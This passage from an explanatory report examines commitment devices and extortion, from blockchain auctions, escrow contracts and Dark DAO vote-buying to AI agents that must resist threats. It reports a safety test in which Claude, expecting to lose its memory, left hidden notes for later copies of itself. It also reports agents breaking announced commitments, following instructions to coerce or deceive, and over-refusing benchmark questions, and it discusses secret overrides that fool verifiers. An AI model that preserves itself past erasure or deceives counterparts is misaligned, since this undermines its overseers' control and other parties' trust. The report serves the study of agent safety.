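| Auctioneer's revenue | 120 | About 0 |

Everyone gains except the auctioneer. The attack fails if bidders' values are too far apart. If the lowest value were 30, the middle bidder could expect 50 from the normal auction and only 40 from the lottery, so he would refuse. The attack can still work if some bidders don't notice the scheme or would refuse the lottery, provided there are enough items.

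Landis and Schwartzbach prove that Ethereum's own auction for space in a block is open to the same attack. *Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments* (2024) finds a similar weakness in a market where an impatient buyer faces two or more sellers. These are mathematical results, not reports of attacks. The auction model assumes that each bidder knows what the space is worth to the others, which is only roughly true in practice.

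### Contracts that resist

Landis and Schwartzbach call a game Stackelberg resilient if letting players deploy contracts, in any order, leaves its equilibrium payoffs unchanged. An attacker needs a threat he can carry out and an outcome he prefers to the normal one, so a designer can protect a game by removing either.

They compare two escrow contracts, which hold a buyer's payment until the seller delivers. In the first, the seller publishes a digital fingerprint of the item, and both sides put down a deposit. If the buyer disputes the delivery, the contract checks the item against the fingerprint. Suppose the price is 100, the item is worth 150 to the buyer, and each deposit is 20. The payoffs below leave out what the item cost the seller.

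| Seller sends | Buyer's response | Buyer's payoff | Seller's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right item | Accepts | 50 | 100 |
| Right item | Disputes falsely | 30 | 100 |
| Wrong item | Accepts | −100 | 100 |
| Wrong item | Disputes | 0 | −20 |

Normally the seller sends the right item and the buyer accepts it. But the seller could first deploy a contract that sends the wrong item unless the buyer binds himself to dispute the right one. The buyer prefers a payoff of 30 to 0, so he binds himself and loses his deposit. The seller gets 100 with or without the contract, so he would deploy it only if he were at least slightly malicious.

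This attack works only if the buyer can bind himself too. If only the seller can deploy a contract, he has to choose what to send before the buyer responds, with no binding promise from the buyer to base that choice on. A buyer who couldn't make an enforceable promise would therefore be safe, much as Schelling's footnote on extortion suggests. A buyer who deployed his own contract first would also be safe, and would keep the power to promise.

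The second escrow contract resists manipulation by whichever party deploys first. It sends contested disputes to an outside arbiter, who sometimes makes mistakes. A seller who provoked a false dispute would risk losing it, so he has no reason to provoke one. The proof requires the arbiter to be right more than half the time and the dispute deposits to be the right size.

Two contracts with the same purpose can thus differ in ways that are hard to spot. Landis and Schwartzbach show that checking for resilience is quick when there are two players and both can see every move, but computationally intractable in general. They also prove that a resilient game stays resilient if some players lose the power to commit. The reverse doesn't hold. Giving a third player that power may rescue the victim of an attack if the third player commits first, but not if he commits last.

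### Restoring the market in secret votes

Many blockchain organizations don't have a secret ballot. In a decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO, members usually get one vote per token, and a smart contract carries out their decisions. Public votes are easy to buy because the buyer can check how they were cast. *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on DAOs, describes services that let someone pay for voting rights without buying the tokens, and gives Paladin Lending as an example.

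Votes can be very cheap to buy. Suppose 1,000 voters with equal voting power would each lose $10 if a proposal passed, and each thinks his vote has a 1 percent chance of deciding the result. Each expects to lose 10 cents by selling his vote, so a buyer could get the 501 votes needed for about $50 and impose losses of $10,000. In many DAOs, a few holders control most of the votes, so a buyer may need to bribe only them.

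Making the votes secret may not solve this, because technology can give voters back the ability to prove what they did. A "Dark DAO" is a scheme that buys votes while hiding who takes part, and pays sellers only if they vote as directed. *DAO Decentralization* (2023) presents a working prototype on Ethereum. The prototype relies on trusted hardware, a type of chip built to run a program that even the machine's owner can't inspect or alter. Roughly, the voter lets the program control his vote, so the buyer trusts the chip instead of the voter. A simpler version is easier to use but hides less.

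*DAO Decentralization* also proves that as voting power becomes more dispersed, bribery can succeed only on a large scale. In the example above, the buyer would need 501 sellers. Arranging that quietly by hand would be hard, but a Dark DAO could remove much of the difficulty.

One proposed countermeasure lets voters secretly change their votes or voting keys, so that evidence of an earlier vote doesn't show which vote was finally counted. This fails if a trusted chip controls the only key that can make the change. Another requires voters to prove that they know their own keys outside any such chip, because a voter who knows his key can always cheat a vote buyer. This could also exclude honest voters who keep their keys in secure hardware. *DAO Decentralization* describes its discussion of countermeasures as only a first step.

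### From trading bots to AI agents

*Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* argues that these markets are a warning for AI agents that rely on commitments. Several of its authors work for Flashbots or the Ethereum Foundation, so they know these markets well but also have an interest in the tools they recommend. They worry most about the mediator, the party that collects agents' commitments and carries them out. Examples include a block producer and an auctioneer who reads every bid and then adds a false one to raise the price.

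AI agents might need mediators for much the same reason traders do. Some methods of cooperation require an agent to show others its internal parameters, which its owner may want to keep private. The agent could instead show them to a mediator who vouches for it, but the mediator could take a bribe to lie. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* also predicts that agents will compete to commit first. It cites earlier experiments in which agents that learned to propose contracts sometimes kept nearly all the gains.

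Cryptographic proofs could replace some of this trust by showing that an agent runs the model it claims to run. When the paper appeared in 2023, such proofs could handle a network the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, but made it 10 to 20 times slower. Watching for cheating and punishing it takes less computation, but works poorly when an agent can gain more from a single act of cheating than it loses from the penalty.

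The evidence from trading bots supports only part of this argument. Bots do read pending orders, outbid one another and fall into traps, and the losses are real. The Stackelberg attacks are theorems, and the claim that AI agents will behave similarly is an analogy. Trading bots are also a poor guide to extortion, because most of them respond only to prices and can't understand a threat. A language-model agent can understand one, and it may reveal its limits in conversation as clearly as the user revealed his minimum of 82 coins in his order.

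*Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* calls for experiments that put AI agents on working commitment devices with real incentives. A direct test of strategic incapacity would vary whether agents' orders are public and whether they can read messages, while allowing rivals to both threaten and trade against them. Comparing the agents' losses would show whether a defense against one kind of exploitation makes the other worse.

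## Whether AI agents can be built with these defenses and checked by others

Unlike a trading bot, a language-model agent can read a threat and act on it, so a developer who wants the agent to lack this ability has to remove it. The agent's rivals must then be able to tell that the ability is gone and believe that the principal won't restore it when a threat arrives.

### Limits a developer could build in

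Suppose Bob wants to protect his software agent from Alice's threats. He could filter its messages, cap its spending, deny it the authority to sign contracts, or stop it from storing what others tell it.

A message filter would delete threats before the agent read them. It will sometimes mistake a hard but honest offer for a threat and delete that too. Bob could also read the deleted messages or switch the filter off without Alice noticing. If she suspects this, she has a reason to send the threat anyway, and she can always threaten Bob directly. A filter is therefore most useful to a principal whom extortionists can't easily identify or reach.

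A spending cap limits what an extortionist can collect. In the extortion game, where carrying out a threat costs the extortionist 10, demanding 40 is profitable if the target complies more than 20 percent of the time. If a cap limited him to demanding 5, the threat would be profitable only if the target complied more than two-thirds of the time. The cap must apply to total payments, because otherwise he could still collect 40 by demanding 5 eight times.

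A bank could enforce the cap and confirm it to anyone who asked, so Alice wouldn't need to trust Bob's agent. She would still want to know whether Bob could raise the cap. If he could, she might demand 40 and tell the agent to get Bob's approval, which would be worthwhile if she thought he would agree more than 20 percent of the time. Making Bob wait a month to raise the cap wouldn't help much, since she could give him a month to pay.

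An agent without signing authority can negotiate, but Bob has to approve the result. If Alice demands a promise that Bob will stay out of the market, the agent can't make it, but it can forward the demand to Bob, who can. Withholding signing authority therefore helps only if Bob is harder to reach than his agent or less likely to give in to threats. It also slows down ordinary business. In the board game that Wyse and colleagues studied, the agents agreed on contracts before anyone moved or traded, so an agent that had to wait for a person's signature would have delayed the whole game.

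Bob could also limit his agent's memory. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that an agent might choose not to store new information to gain a strategic advantage. An agent that forgot each conversation when it ended would be a poor target for a demand that took weeks to carry out. But Alice could repeat her threat every morning, and a demand for immediate payment doesn't depend on memory. The agent would also forget honest offers and its own promises. Erasing its memory may not be enough to make it forget, though. Hadfield and Koh describe a safety test in which Anthropic's model Claude, expecting to lose its memory, tried to leave hidden notes for later copies of itself.

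None of these limits stops Bob from paying Alice himself. To convince her that he won't, he would have to give up some control over his own money or business, and he might then be unable to correct his agent's mistakes.

Bob could instead change what his agent wants. Hadfield and Koh note that a principal often gains by sending a negotiator who is less desperate for a deal than the principal is. A person with exactly the right preferences is hard to find, but a developer could in principle choose an AI agent's preferences quite freely. If both sides chose stubborn agents, they could lose deals that would have benefited both.

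### When observation is slightly unreliable

Even if Bob has limited his agent, Alice may see only imperfect evidence of it. Bagwell's *Commitment and observability in games* (1995) argued that even slight noise in what the second player sees can eliminate the advantage of moving first.

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested this claim with the game below. The payoffs are in German marks, with the leader's listed first.

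| | Follower yields | Follower stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| Leader presses | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| Leader holds back | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

If the follower sees the leader's move, he does best to yield when the leader presses and to stand firm when the leader holds back. The leader therefore presses and gets 4.80. If the two moved at the same time, the leader would do better to hold back, no matter what the follower did. The follower would then stand firm, and the leader would get only 3.20.

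Suppose the follower receives a report of the leader's move that is wrong one time in a hundred. If he is certain that the leader will press, he will treat a report that the leader held back as an error and yield anyway. But then the leader could hold back and collect 6.40, so the follower would be wrong to be certain. If the follower is certain that the leader will hold back, he stands firm whatever the report, and the leader has no reason to press. The only equilibrium in which neither player randomizes is therefore the one where the leader holds back and the follower stands firm, and in it the leader gets no benefit from moving first.

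van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that the result depends on ruling out randomization. In another equilibrium of this game, the leader presses 99 percent of the time. The follower yields whenever the report is that the leader pressed, and about half the time when it is that the leader held back. The leader then averages 4.78, almost as much as with perfect observation. If one report in ten were wrong, the leader would still average 4.60 in the equivalent equilibrium.

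The same reasoning applies to incapacity if it has a drawback. Suppose a target in the extortion game can give up the ability to comply but would lose 5 in missed deals, and the extortionist's check for this ability is wrong 1 percent of the time. If he were certain that every target had given up the ability, he would threaten nobody, whatever his check showed, and a target could avoid the loss of 5 by keeping the ability. If he were certain that every target had kept it, he would threaten them all, and giving it up would raise a target's loss from 40 to 105.

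This game also has an equilibrium with randomization, which is much better for targets. About 99.7 percent of them give up the ability, and the extortionist threatens about 13 percent of those that appear able to comply. Each target loses about 5.1 on average, including the 5 in lost deals.

Huck and Müller's participants were students in Berlin who had a new partner in each round. Once they had some experience, they behaved much as van Damme and Hurkens would predict. The table shows how many leaders pressed.

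| Share of reports that were wrong | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 1% | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 10%, five rounds | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 10%, ten rounds | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

Followers mostly believed what they were told. In the versions with errors, they stood firm in only 16 of the 212 cases where they were told the leader had pressed. Leaders apparently learned to expect this and pressed more often.

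AI agents might not learn the same lesson. Oechssler and Schlag (2001) analyzed the noisy game with many models of learning and evolution and found that almost all of them allow the outcome in which moving first brings no advantage. Theorists also disagree about the right prediction. *Sequential Equilibria in a Class of Infinite Extensive Form Games* (2026) uses a different definition of equilibrium and finds that, when two firms choose their output in turn, the first keeps an advantage if the noise is small enough.

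A related difficulty is that checking takes resources. *Signaling Games with Costly Monitoring* (2023) discusses cases where an observer expects everyone to send the same signal and so has no reason to spend resources looking at it. Likewise, an extortionist who expected every target to be able to comply would not spend resources inspecting a target that had made itself unable to comply.

### Commitments that others see only sometimes

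An observer may also see nothing instead of a misleading report. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) models people who meet at random to play a Prisoner's Dilemma, each represented by an AI. In the paper's illustrative version, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0.

Some people are selfish. Others are conditional cooperators, who place an extra value of 3 on mutual cooperation and are willing to cooperate if they expect the other side to. Each person chooses between an AI that can only cooperate and one that can do either. With no AI available, conditional cooperators cooperate only if they make up at least half of the population, because they can't recognize one another. If everyone can see which AI the other side uses, some conditional cooperators start choosing the AI that can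 only cooperate once their group makes up more than a sixth of the population, and others in the group who see that choice cooperate in response.

If each person sees the other's AI with probability ρ, the required share rises from 1/6 to

1/(6ρ),

provided that ρ is above 1/3. When people see each other's AI half the time, conditional cooperators have to make up more than a third of the population before any of them adopt the restricted AI. It still prevents its user from defecting when nobody can see it, but it then does nothing to encourage the other side to cooperate.

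A restriction that occasionally fails has the opposite effect. If the restricted AI lets its user choose freely 10 percent of the time, and others know this, the required share falls slightly, to about 15.5 percent. The other side can still mostly rely on the commitment, while the user sometimes escapes being exploited. A secret override is more dangerous to a target of extortion, especially when the extortionist loses little by carrying out a threat. If that loss were only 1, a demand for 40 would be worth making even if the target's restriction failed just 3 percent of the time.

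Ao and Wu's main result is that the restricted AI can eliminate demand for itself. Selfish people exploit its users and do better materially, so the share of conditional cooperators falls over time until nobody wants the restriction. Letting people decline to deal with anyone who uses an unrestricted AI can prevent this, because selfish people then also have a reason to adopt the restriction. This doesn't always work, because the model has other equilibria in which selfish people still do better.

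The model is about cooperation and contains no threats, but it suggests that whether a commitment survives depends on who else can see it and whether they can refuse to deal with agents that lack it.

### How one agent could check another

Alice may be able to find out which system Bob's agent runs on without learning what the agent can do. Ao and Wu give the example of the Agent2Agent Protocol, a standard for communication between AI agents. It requires each agent to publish an "Agent Card" listing details such as its provider, version and capabilities, but the card doesn't certify any limits on its behavior.

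*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, a forum post from about 2020, surveys ways advanced AI systems could check one another's commitments. Reading the other side's source code works for small programs like those in program equilibrium, but it reveals much less about a neural network, whose behavior depends on a vast number of learned values. Interpretability researchers try to explain how such networks work internally. According to the post, this probably wouldn't let one agent predict another's decisions in a particular negotiation, especially if the other were more capable or had something to hide.

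Inspecting the agent may not be enough anyway, because it could have changed something elsewhere beforehand. Bob's agent might have no access to his bank account but have already given the password to another program.

Two agents that can't understand each other could ask a much more capable system to examine them both. According to the post, this could be expensive and might not work. Researchers still can't explain most of what the roundworm *C. elegans* does, even though it has only 302 neurons, compared with billions in humans. A reader objected that researchers know how the worm's neurons connect but not how strong the connections are, whereas an AI system could share everything about its network.

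Agents could also rely on chains of trust. If A trusts B because they share many components, and B trusts C because they have a long history together, B can vouch for A and C to each other. Reputation alone is less reliable, because an agent planning a large betrayal has good reason to be honest while the stakes are low.

Simple automatic devices are easier to check because an outsider can see how they work. The post's example is a Soviet system that could reportedly launch a nuclear retaliation based on sensor readings, with little human involvement. Such devices can't adapt to events their designers didn't foresee, and unusual weather has caused near-launches. A spending cap enforced by a bank is a much safer device of this kind. It is easier to verify than anything inside the agent, but it only works for very simple commitments.

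Another reader suggested that agents exchange copies of themselves and test them in invented situations, such as one where the copy could betray its partner. This would measure behavior directly, but small samples can mislead. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) shows that in some games, a leader can lose the entire benefit of a commitment if the follower must infer it from a limited number of observations.

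Samin's policy of giving in occasionally has this weakness. A target that complies 15 percent of the time isn't worth threatening in the extortion game. But if an extortionist tested a copy of it 20 times, he would have a 17 percent chance of seeing it comply at least five times, which would lead him to conclude that threats are profitable. A target that never complies can't mislead him this way, but he might need many tests to be sure that threatening it is unprofitable. If carrying out the threat cost him only 1, he would have to see about 120 refusals in a row to be 95 percent confident of this. These figures assume that the copy responds to a test as it would to a real threat.

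The forum post argues that promises will usually be easier to verify than threats, because verification often takes effort from both sides. A trading partner has a reason to examine proof of a promise, but the target of a threat may prefer not to examine proof of the threat. Incapacity is more like a promise in this respect, because the target wants to prove it and the extortionist wants to avoid wasting money on a threat that can't succeed. However, the target may be reluctant to reveal what else an inspection would show.

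### Giving language models a surrogate goal

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether a language model could adopt a surrogate goal. They wanted the model to respond to a threat to burn money exactly as it would to an ordinary threat that cost the threatener the same amount.

The researchers used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, then filtered and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company called ScamCo tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. In the ordinary version, ScamCo threatens to spend money spreading rumors about his restaurant if he refuses. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same amount of money. Each scenario also had a version with a pointless threat, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas. The model had to recommend giving in or refusing, and the researchers sampled 20 answers to each threat.

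Preliminary tests showed that the models' normal responses were a poor starting point. Some models seemed inclined never to give in, which would have made the surrogate goal trivial to add. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as much as to harmful ones. The researchers suspect that truly pointless threats are rare in training data, because if someone in a story threatens to bake nine very salty loaves of bread, the target probably has a reason to mind.

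The researchers told the models to ignore empty threats and give in to highly effective ones, with examples of each, to get more varied and sensible behavior. The main results therefore show how well a model can treat two threats alike, not how it would respond to threats without such guidance.

They compared three main approaches:

- **Simple prompt:** The model received an explanation of surrogate goals and an instruction to adopt one.
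- **Fine-tuning:** The researchers trained a model further, using responses to ordinary threats as the correct responses to surrogate threats.
- **Three steps:** The model first decided whether a scenario contained a threat to burn money. If so, it rewrote the scenario with the corresponding ordinary threat. It then responded to the rewritten scenario in a new context, with no record of the earlier steps.

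The third approach separates the steps so that the model chooses its response without being shown that the threat is only to burn money. With that information, the model might refuse more often than it should, because refusing would do its user no harm. The separation prevents this, provided that the model detects and rewrites the threat correctly.

The researchers measured accuracy by comparing how often a model gave in to each surrogate threat with how often it had originally given in to the matching ordinary threat. They also checked for side effects in 1,216 scenarios where the model could stop money from burning but nobody was threatening to burn it. In some of these, a bush fire was approaching a house with money inside.

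| Method | Accuracy on surrogate threats | Change in behavior without a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt, with written reasoning | Much worse than the other methods | Slightly over 5% |
| Simple prompt, without written reasoning | Much worse than the other methods | Over 10% |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9% |
| Three steps | Close second | At most 1–5%, depending on the model |

Accuracy matters because if the agent gives in to surrogate threats even slightly less often than to ordinary ones, an extortionist will keep threatening what the principal cares about.

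Fine-tuning and the three-step method barely changed how the models responded to ordinary threats or their scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding. The simple prompt made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on some of these tests, apparently because the model refused more questions, but it didn't hurt GPT-4's scores. Oesterheld and colleagues favor the three-step method overall because it had the fewest side effects.

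Refusals also weakened some of the evidence, because GPT-3.5 declined to rewrite threats so often that the researchers had usable three-step results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios. They fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, in April 2024, training it on 69 scenarios and testing it on the other 32. They found that it learned better from its own responses than from GPT-4's.

These models all date from 2023 and 2024, so their refusals and their weakness for pointless threats may be poor evidence of how current agents behave. The three-step design doesn't depend on a particular model, and newer models should be better at detecting and rewriting threats.

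The experiment didn't include a threatener who had to choose between the two threats, so it couldn't show whether the surrogate goal would deflect threats. It also didn't test whether a threatener would believe the goal was real. The three-step method would make it easy for Bob to cheat. Its first step identifies every harmless threat, so he could change a line of code to make the agent refuse them all. Alice would need to verify the code running when she made her threat, not just the code Bob had published.

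Parties to a real dispute can also do more than give in or refuse. A business owner facing negative advertisements might run positive ones, but it isn't clear what the matching response to burning money would be.

### How recent agents respond to threats

Experiments with newer models suggest that their responses to threats depend heavily on the model and the situation. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, had pairs of agents schedule meetings for their users. An agent instructed to negotiate fairly got its user's preferred time in only 2.7 percent of runs. When the researchers told it to use coercion, it succeeded in 53.5 percent, but 44.7 percent ended with no meeting. (The second figure may be too high, because these runs allowed only eight turns instead of 12.)

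Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the target in most of the failed negotiations. It tended to offer a compromise instead of giving in, and the coercing agent usually held out for more. Across 18 pairings of models, coercion improved the coercing agent's average result in nine and worsened it in seven. Whether a threat is worth making therefore depends on which model receives it, as the theory of refusal would predict. In other tests, where one agent needed another's approval, targets that rejected a request after a threat usually identified the coercion and said it did not affect their decision.

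These results don't show whether a reputation for refusing would prevent threats, because the researchers told the agents to make threats. An agent that resists threats can still be deceived. When Smith and colleagues told the scheduling agent to deceive its counterpart, it got the preferred time in 69.7 percent of runs, and only 13.4 percent ended without a meeting.

Models playing national leaders were even less willing to give way. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 simulated nuclear crises between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each turn, both sides simultaneously announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match it. Threats provoked escalation more often than compliance, and no model chose accommodation or withdrawal, although some reduced the level of violence. Conflict came sooner when both sides found each other credible.

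Payne's results also show how a change of setting can make an agent's record misleading. GPT-5.2 often seemed passive in games without a deadline and lost all of them, but it won 75 percent of its games with a deadline. Claude won every game without a deadline and a third of those with one. An opponent who had tested either model only without a deadline would have badly misjudged how it would behave under time pressure.

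Closing a channel to block threats can also block reassurance. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had models choose each period whether to attack or do nothing. Each agent did best by attacking while the other did nothing, but both preferred peace to attacking each other. The game ended as soon as anyone attacked. Four models played 20 games in each of four conditions.

| Condition | Games that ended in an attack |
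|---|---|
| Two agents, no messages, unknown length | 65% |
| Same, with public messages | 42.5% |
| Three agents, no messages | 81.3% |
| Two agents, no messages, known length | 100% |

An agent could promise peace and then attack, but the messages still reduced the share of games that ended in an attack by about a third. A filter that blocked every message would have eliminated this benefit, although the experiment doesn't show what would happen if a filter removed only threats.

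Language models also reject some offers that would leave them better off. Studies summarized in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) found that models often turn down low offers in the ultimatum game, as people do, unless told to act as purely rational maximizers. But models don't simply copy human behavior, since *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found that only one of twelve made offers matching the human average of 40 percent of the total. If a single instruction can make an agent accept low offers, an extortionist who sees it reject one can't be sure it will reject the next, because its principal may have changed the instruction in between.

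An agent could announce that it will refuse threats, but other agents may not believe it. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three frontier models in six games. In each game, agents made a private plan, publicly announced an action and then acted. Agents that broke their word had usually planned to. In the conditions with the most deception, more than 90 percent of the deviations were already in the private plan. A model that was perfectly honest in one game could break its word almost every time in another.

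Some models treated announcements as binding and others treated them as empty talk. The resulting payoff gaps appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. An agent that sincerely announces that it will refuse threats may therefore still receive them from a model that ignores announcements.
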